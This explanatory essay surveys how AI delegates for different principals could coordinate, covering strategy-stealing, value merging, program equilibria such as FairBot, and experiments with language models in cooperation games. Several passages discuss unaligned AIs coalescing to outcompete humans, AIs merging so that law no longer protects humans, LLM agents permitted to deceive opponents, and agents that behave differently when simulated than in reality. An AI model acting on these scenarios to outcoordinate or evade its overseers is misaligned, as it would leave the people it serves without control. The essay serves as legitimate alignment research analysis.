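# How AI systems serving different humans could act as one coalition: transparency, contracts, negotiation and compromise agents

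## Why many aligned AIs might lose ground to one unaligned AI

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them want. Most of this work concerns the relationship between a single AI system and the person or organisation it acts for, which economists call the principal. An AI system that acts, negotiates or signs agreements for one principal is that principal's delegate, and it is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. Aligned delegates don't necessarily cooperate. If two rival companies each have an aligned delegate, the delegates will work against each other because the companies do.

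Conflict of this kind is old, but it becomes more dangerous if some powerful AI system is unaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users do not share. Such a system can put everything it controls behind one set of aims. Humans might control far more in total but waste much of it on duplicated work, broken agreements and quarrels over who gets what. Researchers have therefore proposed ways for delegates with different principals to act more like a single agent. The delegates could inspect each other, make contracts they cannot break, or negotiate for their principals, or several principals could build one AI system together. How much these methods are needed depends on how much disunity weakens the humans, and one influential argument implies that it weakens them very little.

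### The argument from symmetry

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, a short mathematical post on the forum LessWrong. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action, and then one unit of a good is divided among the players, with no negative shares. The division depends on the players' actions and on a fact about the world that nobody knows. Taylor uses the shares to represent power over the future. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares, so that players' identities make no difference.

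Now suppose one coalition contains 99 of every 100 players and a rival bloc contains the rest. The majority divides itself into 99 groups, each the size of the rival. Each group adopts the rival's policy and, if that policy is a random mixture of plans, makes its own independent draws from it. The game then has 100 interchangeable blocs, so by symmetry each expects a hundredth share, and the majority expects 99 hundredths. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

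The guarantee weakens when the coalition's size is not a multiple of the bloc's. A coalition of 60 players facing a bloc of 40 can form only one copy of its opponent, so the proof guarantees it only half. A reader of the post pointed out that in some games a majority can get no more than the guaranteed amount.

The 99 groups do not have to cooperate with each other. Taylor counts this in the argument's favour, because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that relied on keeping secrets across the whole majority would be fragile. But each group must be as well coordinated internally as the rival. If the rival is a thousand players acting on one plan, each group must be too.

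Taylor also proves that a united group can win more than its proportional share. For example, in one possible game, every player names a number from a very long list, and those who named the most popular number split the whole prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly all of the prize, since outsiders can only guess the number. Under rules like these, humans who acted as one could hope for more than their 99%.

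Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, turned the theorem into a claim about AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The strategy-stealing assumption is the premise that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size has a corresponding plan that would win them roughly as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run.

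"Stealing" is a term from game theory and doesn't require spying. Christiano explained in the comments under the post that an aligned AI can look for good plans using the same methods as the unaligned AI. Making money is the easiest case, because the aligned AI can run the same kind of business and send the profits to a different bank account. Other cases are harder because, as Taylor had already noted, good moves depend on a group's position. A group must therefore adapt its rival's approach to its own circumstances, and nobody has a general method for doing that.

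Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to serve as a default while people look for exceptions, though he does not believe it is strictly true. The post lists eleven exceptions, starting with failure to solve alignment. Humans cannot copy a strategy of building a brilliant AI if that AI will not work for them. Several other exceptions involve human weaknesses, such as the need to stay alive and the risk of being manipulated.

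### Short-term unity and coordination

The ninth item on the list, "Short-term unity and coordination", is about the internal unity that Taylor's proof assumes. Christiano credits the item to Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about cooperation between AIs since at least 2008.

Some agents have long-term goals that are easy to state, represent formally and reason about, and AIs may be especially likely to have such goals. Two such agents can write down an explicit compromise between their goals and start pursuing it. Humans who want to keep their influence flexible have no finished goal to put into a compromise, so they have to run a joint venture and then decide how to govern the resources it produces. The unaligned AIs, holding 1%, could therefore form a highly efficient coalition while the humans, in Christiano's words, "cannot form 99 other coalitions to compete". A large group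 of people with shared, explicit values could in principle gain the same advantage over everyone else, though Christiano thinks this is unlikely to be a major force.

Lukas Finnveden, in the comments on Christiano's post, grouped this failure with others that occur because some goals are easier to gather influence for. People may find it easier to build AIs and institutions that pursue goals they can check, and agents of any kind find it easier to coordinate around simple goals. On this reading, humans are at a disadvantage because their values are complex and unfinished, and better relations between governments or companies would not remove that disadvantage.

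Christiano replies that the damage can be no larger than the efficiency a big coalition gains, and that good governance can recover part of that. Humans could hold lotteries that concentrate influence in one winner, divide a coalition's proceeds equitably and negotiate about uses later, give members votes that overrule certain uses, delegate different kinds of authority to different systems, or rely on trusted parties. Christiano expects such methods to be good enough, but concedes that many of them work much better among people who have similar preferences or trust one another to be reasonable. Dai answers under the same post that coordination could be hard, citing the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. Dai's own uncertainty covers the full range of possibilities, and neither Dai nor Christiano offers numbers.

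Christiano adds that a majority need not copy a dangerous minority's strategy if it can stop the minority instead. That is fair, but stopping the minority also requires cooperation. Coalitions tend to fail when, as here, members must give something up to take part but are protected even if they stay out.

### Three principals and one project

People can waste resources even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, three principals might each hold 30 units of something valuable, such as money or computing power. They can invest in a common project that increases the total investment by half and splits the proceeds equally among all three, including anyone who invested nothing. If all three invest, the project turns 90 units into 135 and each principal ends with 45. If nobody invests, each keeps 30. If only two invest, the project turns 60 units into 90 and everyone receives 30. The free rider,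 who also kept the original 30, ends with 60.

Each principal therefore faces these payoffs:

| How many of the other two invest | Payoff from investing | Payoff from keeping the 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 60 |
| One | 30 | 45 |
| Neither | 15 | 30 |

Keeping the money pays 15 units more in every row, because an invested unit becomes one and a half units and the investor gets back only a third of that, or half a unit. So each principal, reasoning correctly, keeps the 30. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Yet if all three invested, each would have 45 instead of 30. That change would be a Pareto improvement, which means it would help at least one of them, and in this case all three, without hurting anyone.

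The principals would get there if they could commit to investing. Suppose they sign a contract that imposes a fine of 20 on anyone who doesn't invest, and someone reliably collects it. A lone free rider now ends with 40, instead of the 45 they would have had by investing. Any fine above 15 leaves a lone free rider worse off than investing would. A commitment device is anything that, like the fine, makes breaking a promise either impossible or worse for the person who made it than keeping it.

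Repeating the game can sometimes replace the fine. In the slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes the standard method, which is to cooperate until someone betrays the group and never cooperate again after that. If the three principals received a fresh 30 units every round, a free rider would gain 15 once and then lose 15 in every later round. Investing is then an equilibrium if each principal values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But a contest for lasting influence may have no later rounds, in which case the threat of future punishment wouldn't deter anyone.

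Better alignment does not help here. Even if every principal had a perfectly aligned delegate, each delegate would keep the 30 units, because that serves its principal best. Stefan Torges argues more generally in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that successful alignment does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems.

Even a tiny difference in aims can leave agents much worse off. In one of Conitzer's examples, two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality between 0 and 100 in steps of ten. The lower choice sets the quality of the whole service. Both agents care mainly about that overall quality, but each has a slight incentive to be the lower one. If both choose 100, each gets 111. If one drops to 90, it gets 112 and its partner gets 90. The partner then does better by dropping too, and the same incentive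 applies at every step until both choose zero and get 11 each, about a tenth of what they would have got by both choosing 100.

A single agent that owned all 90 units in the three-principal example would invest them and have 135. If an unaligned AI with 90 units competed with the three principals, each side would start with half the resources. After one round, the principals would still have 90 units, which would be 40% of the new total of 225. Under Taylor's theorem, they would have kept half if they could have acted as one bloc. A very large majority can tolerate some of this waste, but the loss grows if the same failure recurs.

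### What one agent never has to solve

The owner of all 90 units has no promises to enforce between parts of its holdings, but the three principals have to make sure that each of them actually invests. To coordinate as tightly as one agent, they would have to do this without effort.

The owner also knows what its own resources could do elsewhere, but the principals may not know this about each other. Suppose one of them says its 30 units could earn 50 in another business, so it will join only if it is paid 50. The other two cannot tell whether this is true or an attempt to get a bigger share. If all three make the same false claim, they demand 150 units from a project that yields 135, and the project collapses even though everyone would have gained from it.

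Finally, the principals have to agree on how to divide 45 units of gain, a problem the owner doesn't have. If talks fail, each principal gets 30 units, which game theorists call the disagreement point. All three would do better with payments of 45 each, but they would also do better with payments of 73, 31 and 31, and the principal who would receive 73 may hold out for that split. Perfect enforcement would make any such agreement binding, but the principals would still have to choose one.

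These difficulties make each other worse. A principal who cannot verify a claim will hesitate to accept a division based on it, and nobody concedes much in a negotiation if the other side can break the agreement afterwards.

### Merging values

Value merging, in which several agents replace their separate goals with one combined goal that they all pursue, would remove all of these problems at once. No agent has a reason to break a promise or lie to a partner, because doing so would damage its own goal. The combined goal also settles who should hold which resources, so the agents only have to bargain once, before the merger, over how much weight each original goal will carry.

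*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) suggests that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. It focuses on merging, in which AIs combine their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their choices. Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines used the same law among themselves that protected human property, much as retirees choosing a country mostly need their neighbours to obey the law. One consequence of merging, Dai argues, is that AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so this protection could disappear.

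The other consequence is for alignment research. Many researchers want aligned AI to stay competitive with unaligned AI. If coordination is part of being competitive, their alignment methods must preserve an AI's ability to coordinate, and Dai doubts that some of these methods do. For example, a corrigible AI, one that lets humans correct it or shut it down, seemingly cannot merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way.

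*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) shows that even agents with perfectly explicit goals cannot always merge. In its example, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips and another wants at least 60% made into staples. Each gets one point only if it succeeds. If they build a successor that maximises the sum of their points, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is minute. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. A coin toss between the goals might satisfy both, but a standard expected-utility maximiser has no reason to use one.

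Differing beliefs can also keep AIs from merging. In Dai's other case, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Its contents are worth 3 points to each AI, and an attempt to open it uses up 2 points. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 points from trying its own and would go ahead. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect 1.35 points from an attempt, and leave the safe shut. Knowing this, the two AIs would not merge. Dai concluded that merged AIs might follow a broader standard of rationality than ordinary decision theory, so the examples rule out some ways of merging but not merging altogether.

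Humans have a more basic reason to refuse a merger. Someone who expects to learn, reflect and perhaps change their mind over decades cannot hand over a finished goal. Merging on today's best guess would give up the flexibility that makes influence worth having. The combined goal could instead refer to whatever each person eventually comes to want, but the merged AI would then depend on those people staying alive and free from manipulation. Christiano lists both needs among the reasons humans could fall behind. One commenter on Dai's post also observed that a human shown a supposedly perfect average of their own desires and an opponent's could not verify it, and would probably reject a fair one.

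### Enforcement or bargaining?

Readers of Dai's post argued about which of the remaining difficulties does the most harm if humans will not merge. One commenter thought bargaining was the big obstacle to human cooperation and saw no special reason for AIs to escape it. Children fight over a toy, couples argue about the dishes and countries go to war because they cannot agree on who gets what.

Dai replied that enforcement usually matters more. Large companies suffer from shirking, political infighting and the expense of monitoring staff, and these problems get worse as companies grow. Everyone might agree to stop, but nobody could enforce the agreement. Dai also gave the example of academia, where a university can enforce an agreement to reward published papers but has no comparable way to enforce one that rewards work on the most important problems. Researchers therefore chase publications,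 and better bargaining would not change that.

The commenter then proposed that war happens only when the two sides do not both know who would win, since otherwise they would agree to avoid the costs. Dai answered with an example in which everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side a trillion dollars. With enforceable agreements, they could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on nine of the ten faces, saving a trillion dollars each. Without enforcement, A could lose the roll and attack anyway, which would raise the probability of B's defeat to 0.99 (0.9 from the roll, plus 0.9 of the remaining 0.1 from the war). B would therefore be better off refusing the die. B could instead surrender if A compensated it for its lost chance of survival, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control.

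The example shows that shared knowledge and an obvious bargain are not enough when one side can go back on the deal. It does not show that enforcement alone is enough, because Dai stipulated the odds and the die settled the division, and real parties dispute both. Another participant pointed out that people have reason to deceive each other about the likely losses from a war, and that greater intelligence may improve deception as quickly as it improves detection. Dai thought that easier enforcement would probably be enough to make coordination much easier, and that AIs able to inspect their own utility functions might also find bargaining easier. In the three-principal example, collecting a fine largely secures the agreement, but only because the rules already fix equal shares.

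### Doubts about AI coordination

The ninth failure matters much less if AIs coordinate no better than people, as Jonathan Paulson argued in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023). AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so merging their utility functions may be no more realistic than merging those of humans. Reading another AI's source code may be like studying a person's MRI scan, which nobody can interpret even though it contains all the information. An AI could run a copy of its counterpart to see what it does in various situations, but safely isolating a capable AI for such a test is as hard for an AI as it is for a human. Similar training doesn't guarantee coordination either, since humans are even more alike and still fight.

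A participant in the earlier discussion of Dai's post added that breaking an agreement may be easier for software. Humans have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from punishment, while a program might copy itself anywhere in the world. AIs could also differ from each other more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

Defenders of the idea answered that AIs need no explicit utility functions to merge. They can negotiate, jointly build a successor whose values represent a compromise, and then give it their resources. The nearest human equivalent may be raising children together, which is slow and imprecise. Dai also argued more generally that designers can search a far larger space of possible minds than evolution did, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans, and that competition will favour them. A critic replied that competition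 also favours agents that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai meant only cooperation that some mechanism makes mutual, so the argument depends on whether such mechanisms can exist.

Experiments with language models offer limited evidence, because most of the models are now old. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version of the three principals' problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games of it in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were all at least as cooperative as the typical human player, although Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave models a game with the same structure as the common project, with three players, a fixed contribution, and ten rounds announced in advance. Cooperation varied with the size of the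 incentives, and the models shifted towards keeping their money as the end approached, as a player that fears only future punishment would.

Models did worse when they had to settle who would give way. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists GPT-4 and other models as performing worse than humans at this game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that GPT-4 could not keep up a simple pattern of taking turns, and its own experiments found that "stronger" models can make collective results worse when resources are scarce. Prompting a model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own significantly improved coordination, which suggests that the models understood their partners better than their play showed. At least for these models, agreeing on terms was a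 bigger problem than willingness to cooperate, which fits the view of Dai's critic better than Dai's own.

Paulson's doubts apply to the unaligned side too. A commenter asked what would happen if billions of uploaded copies of the mathematician John von Neumann decided they should be in charge. Paulson answered that the copies would not decide anything collectively, because even cooperating with a near-copy of yourself is not trivial, and that most would end up working with some group of humans. But copies of a person would each care about their own life and status, while copies of an AI that cares only about the total number of paperclips would have no private interests to set them against each other.

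## Agents that can read each other's code

The three principals with a common project would all have invested if someone had reliably fined free riders. AI delegates might cooperate without anyone to impose fines. A delegate is software, so its principal could publish its code before anyone acts, and the other delegates could work out from the code what it will do. If the code makes a delegate invest whenever its partners will, they can rely on it to do so, because a delegate that would cheat them has different code.

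Game theorists study this idea with program games, also known as open-source games. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other programs and outputs an action. The actions determine the payoffs. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. The theory assumes that the published code is the code that runs, which is hard to guarantee in practice.

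Most of this work uses a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

As in the common project, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 1 each.

### Cooperating only with a copy

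*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a very short program that changes this outcome. The program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by switching, so the two copies are a program equilibrium, even if the players meet only once.

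In the common project, each principal could likewise submit a program that invests the principal's 30 units if all three programs are identical and keeps them otherwise. A principal who submitted anything else would end with at most 30 units instead of 45, without anyone having to collect a fine.

Several people found this program independently. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that the setting goes back to about 1984 and that researchers reinvented it perhaps three times. He also explained that the program is impractical because both programs defect if their texts differ at all, even if one author only types an extra space or uses an equivalent wording such as "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives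 the example of an added comment, which has no effect on what a program does.

Two principals who talk beforehand can agree to use the same code, but companies that build delegates separately, perhaps years apart and for many other tasks too, will not produce identical code. A program could carry a list of approved partners, but then people have to decide in advance whom to trust. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot and compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

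### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz also worked out which outcomes programs of this kind can sustain, a result called the folk theorem for program equilibrium. A set of payoffs can occur in equilibrium exactly when the players could reach it by acting independently, with random choices allowed, and every player gets at least their minimax value. That value is the most a player can still secure when all the others try to hold that player down. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect.

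To prove this, Tennenholtz wrote a longer program with two lists. The first gives each player's action if all the texts match. The second gives a punishment for each player whose text differs, which holds that player to the minimax value. Every player already gets at least that much when the texts match, so nobody has a reason to submit a different text.

Game theorists had long known similar theorems for repeated games. Readable programs achieve the same results in a single round, so they could work even in a contest with no later rounds.

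The theorem also covers unequal outcomes. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, they average 1.2 and 2.4 respectively, and programs can enforce that outcome. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Readable code could therefore solve enforcement, the problem Dai thought mattered most, but it wouldn't determine which agreement to enforce.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

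A more robust program would base its choice on what its opponent's code does, however that code is written. Barasz and colleagues studied one such program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If FairBot's proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

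Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is not obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It says that if a formal system can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". The system can prove from the FairBots' code that if this statement has a proof, they will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, so the FairBots find it and cooperate. No similar argument leads them to defect, because FairBot needs a proof only to cooperate.

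It may seem that the proof comes from nowhere. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline how it works:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself. Take the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, both agents will cooperate."
2. Suppose the sentence has a proof. Then the agents can prove what the sentence states, and they can also prove that it has a proof. Together these give a proof that both will cooperate.
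3. Agents that find such a proof do cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both agents cooperate.
4. That is exactly what the sentence states, so steps 2 and 3 have just proved it. The sentence therefore has a proof, and both agents cooperate.

This argument holds even if the two programs have different text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

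### When the search for a proof has a limit

FairBot as described can search forever, which no real program can do. Critch and colleagues studied versions that stop after checking every possible proof up to a certain length. Their program DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is FairBot with such a limit. Its counterpart, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

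When the limit on proof length is high enough, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier. CUPOD cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length explains both results. If there is a short proof that two CUPODs will defect, they will find it and defect. Because of this, the theorem implies that such a proof does exist, so they defect.

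Critch and colleagues described two DUPOCs to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several talks and gave them around five minutes to discuss what the programs would do. About 95% wrongly predicted that the search would end without finding a proof and that the programs would defect. They usually reasoned that each program must prove something about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on without end. The self-referential sentence avoids this regress.

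Agents can cooperate without being certain that the other will. Critch and colleagues also describe programs that cooperate with probability *q* if they can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. The probability that two of these both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% if *q* is 95%. Two agents also cooperate if each only tries to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too".

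Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for companies and governments, whose rules and internal culture can work like source code. Two institutions that cooperate mainly because neither knows the other well may start to defect once each can see how the other works. Before revealing this, each should adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. They could then inspect each other and sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement would need no penalties, because each side's own policy would make it true. This is an analogy, since the theorems concern formal proofs and people rarely have such exact rules.

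Even simple pairings are hard to predict. Critch and colleagues suspect that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD, but they could not prove it. If designers cannot foresee how two programs of a few lines will interact, it makes little sense to assume, as equilibrium theory does, that each designer has chosen the best program against the other's.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do, instead of trying to prove it. But if two programs both did this, each simulation would start another, forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a simple program that avoids this problem, known as the epsilon-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε (epsilon), it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does.

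When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. But each program has a chance ε of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain. The chain averages 1/ε programs, including the first, or 20 programs if ε is 0.05. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and each earlier program does the same, back to the first.

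It is easy to work out how an opponent should respond. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p*. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The table of payoffs amounts to a simple rule: a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. On average, the opponent therefore gets

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 1 + 2ε + *p*(1 − 2ε).

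If ε is less than one half, the opponent's expected payoff grows with *p*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. With ε at 0.05, an opponent that always cooperates gets 2 and one that always defects gets 1.1. The defector gets 0.1 more than it would from mutual defection because ending the chain requires the FairBot to cooperate sometimes, even with a defector.

The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real interaction. An opponent that could tell the difference could cooperate when simulated and defect in reality.

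Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, the simulation stands in for the previous round. The same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for games played once. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBots that simulate and FairBots that look for proofs cooperate with each other, so the method does not create new groups that cooperate only among themselves.

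### What simulation can sustain

Simulating the other player once and copying the result does not sustain cooperation in every game. In an example from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player can either return $4 and keep $2 or cheat by keeping it all. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. A program that cheats at random a quarter of the time still receives the money three times in four and earns $2.25 on average, more than the $2 it would get by never cheating. If the first player's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, any cheating lowers the second player's average earnings.

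Games with three or more players are harder. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both opponents starts two chains of simulations, each of which may start two more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for small ε the process will probably never end. With ε at 0.05, the chance that it ends is at most about 5%.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent sometimes works, but it fails when programs must punish a particular player. If the simulated opponent defects, the program cannot determine whether that opponent defected first or was punishing someone else.

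Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program set the depth of its simulations at the start. Every program receives a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, but gives them the list with some of the first numbers removed, so their counts are lower and the simulations eventually stop. Each program also sees a whole imaginary history of play, which shows who defected first.

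If all the programs receive the same random list, this design supports a full folk theorem. Players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax value, including outcomes in which they coordinate their random choices. The programs must store the results of earlier simulations, because otherwise the average running time is infinite when ε is small.

Without a shared list, one program may detect a defection that another misses. The folk theorem still holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, as long as each player gets more than the minimax value. The common project is one of these games, because every principal who invests adds 15 units to everyone's total whatever the others do. Three delegates could therefore sustain full investment by simulation alone.

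In other games, punishment works only if the punishers act together. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing. If any two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector. Compared with cooperating, a defector therefore gains 4 if the other two don't both hire lawyers and loses only 1 if they do.

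Programs that only simulate each other cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness. A program can detect only defections that occur at shallower depths than its own. The first pirate could therefore choose to defect only when its depth reaches a cutoff, set at the highest depth it reaches at least three-quarters of the time. To deter this, the second pirate would have to be deeper than the cutoff at least three-quarters of the time. But the second pirate could then defect at those depths, and to deter that, the first pirate would have to be deeper still at least three-quarters of the time. This is impossible, because the cutoff is already the highest depth the first pirate reaches that often.

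So private inspection may not be enough for a coalition when discipline requires several members to act at once. A public source of random numbers would fix this in theory, but the members would also have to let each other run their delegates repeatedly with random numbers the tester chooses, which is much more than publishing a description.

### Language models as authors and judges

People have found it hard to write programs for these games. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Oesterheld recalled to Filan that many programs in an early tournament merely searched their opponent's text for particular words. He thought that the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

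Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models do better. They first gave models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes on programs that use randomness. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of about one in eight is high for deciding whether to trust another agent.

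The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs. Over ten rounds, each agent in a pair submitted a program, saw how it did, read the opponent's code and wrote a new one. Each program played ten turns of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, told others to avoid deception and exploitation as well, and allowed a third group to deceive.

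Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other two types did, but did not earn substantially more than the agents they played against. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the other two types. The researchers also simulated a population in which types that earned more became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could win, depending on the starting mix.

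These results are weak evidence about the effects of readable code, because players who meet repeatedly can cooperate without reading each other's code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs grew simpler and came to resemble tit for tat. The experiments also had only two players at a time.

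Glass, a 2026 experiment, removed the history. One player holds 60 units and either splits them equally with a second player or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Each additional unit adds less to a player's payoff, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one.

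Nine strategies played every possible pairing. A strategy that shares only with those who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models, one from a different company, repeated the judging and agreed with the first model on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. The disagreements all concerned subtle cases, such as whether a strategy was too lenient towards exploiters.

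Prose strategies avoid the extra-space problem, because a judge can recognise the same policy in different words. But a promise to share with anyone who would share in return is as circular as FairBot, and no theorem determines whether two players who both make that promise should share. The judge decided that they should. Glass attributes this result to the judge rather than the strategies, so another judge could decide differently. The game also assumes that players will do what their documents say.

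### Programs that trust everyone

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They give the comic example of a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly will not. The virus is in a sense cooperating unconditionally, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it to their friends.

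They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second check screens out opponents that cooperate with anyone, but it requires a slightly stronger proof system. Proving that FairBot would defect against a constant defector requires showing that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists, which assumes that the ordinary rules of arithmetic are consistent. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot takes that consistency as an extra axiom.

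The four designs behave as follows:

| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Epsilon-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε, otherwise defects |

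Exploiting programs that always cooperate might have a wider benefit. Critch and colleagues note that programs like PrudentBot could drive these unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for the defectors that exploit them to survive. But a coalition of human principals may contain members whose delegates cooperate unconditionally by mistake, and the other members may prefer to protect those members.

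Glass included a strategy for each view. The first takes from exploiters and from anyone who shares with exploiters. The second treats each opponent the way that opponent would treat someone who always shares. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish defectors, but they also punish each other, because only the second shares with opponents that always share.

Glass then simulated competition among the nine strategies from 2,000 random starting mixes. In about 80% of the runs, unconditional sharers died out, and in about 20% they were protected and survived. Total welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two resulting populations. When a small share of the simulated authors cared about everyone's welfare, the outcome in which unconditional sharers were protected was no longer stable.

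### Too many equilibria

Delegates that can read each other's code and punish each other may still fail to cooperate if they require different terms. Suppose one principal's program accepts only the outcome that gives its principal 2.4 and the other principal 1.2, while the other principal's program accepts only the outcome that gives each of them 2. Each program detects that the other will not accept its terms and defects, so both principals get 1, which is less than they would have got under either agreement.

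FairBot does not solve this. Barasz and colleagues observe that in games more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma, programs like theirs turn the original problem into a coordination or bargaining problem without showing how to resolve it. They find it easier to imagine two agents that can read each other's code agreeing to cooperate than three such agents agreeing on how to divide a prize that they lose if no majority forms. Choosing a fair division requires a separate theory.

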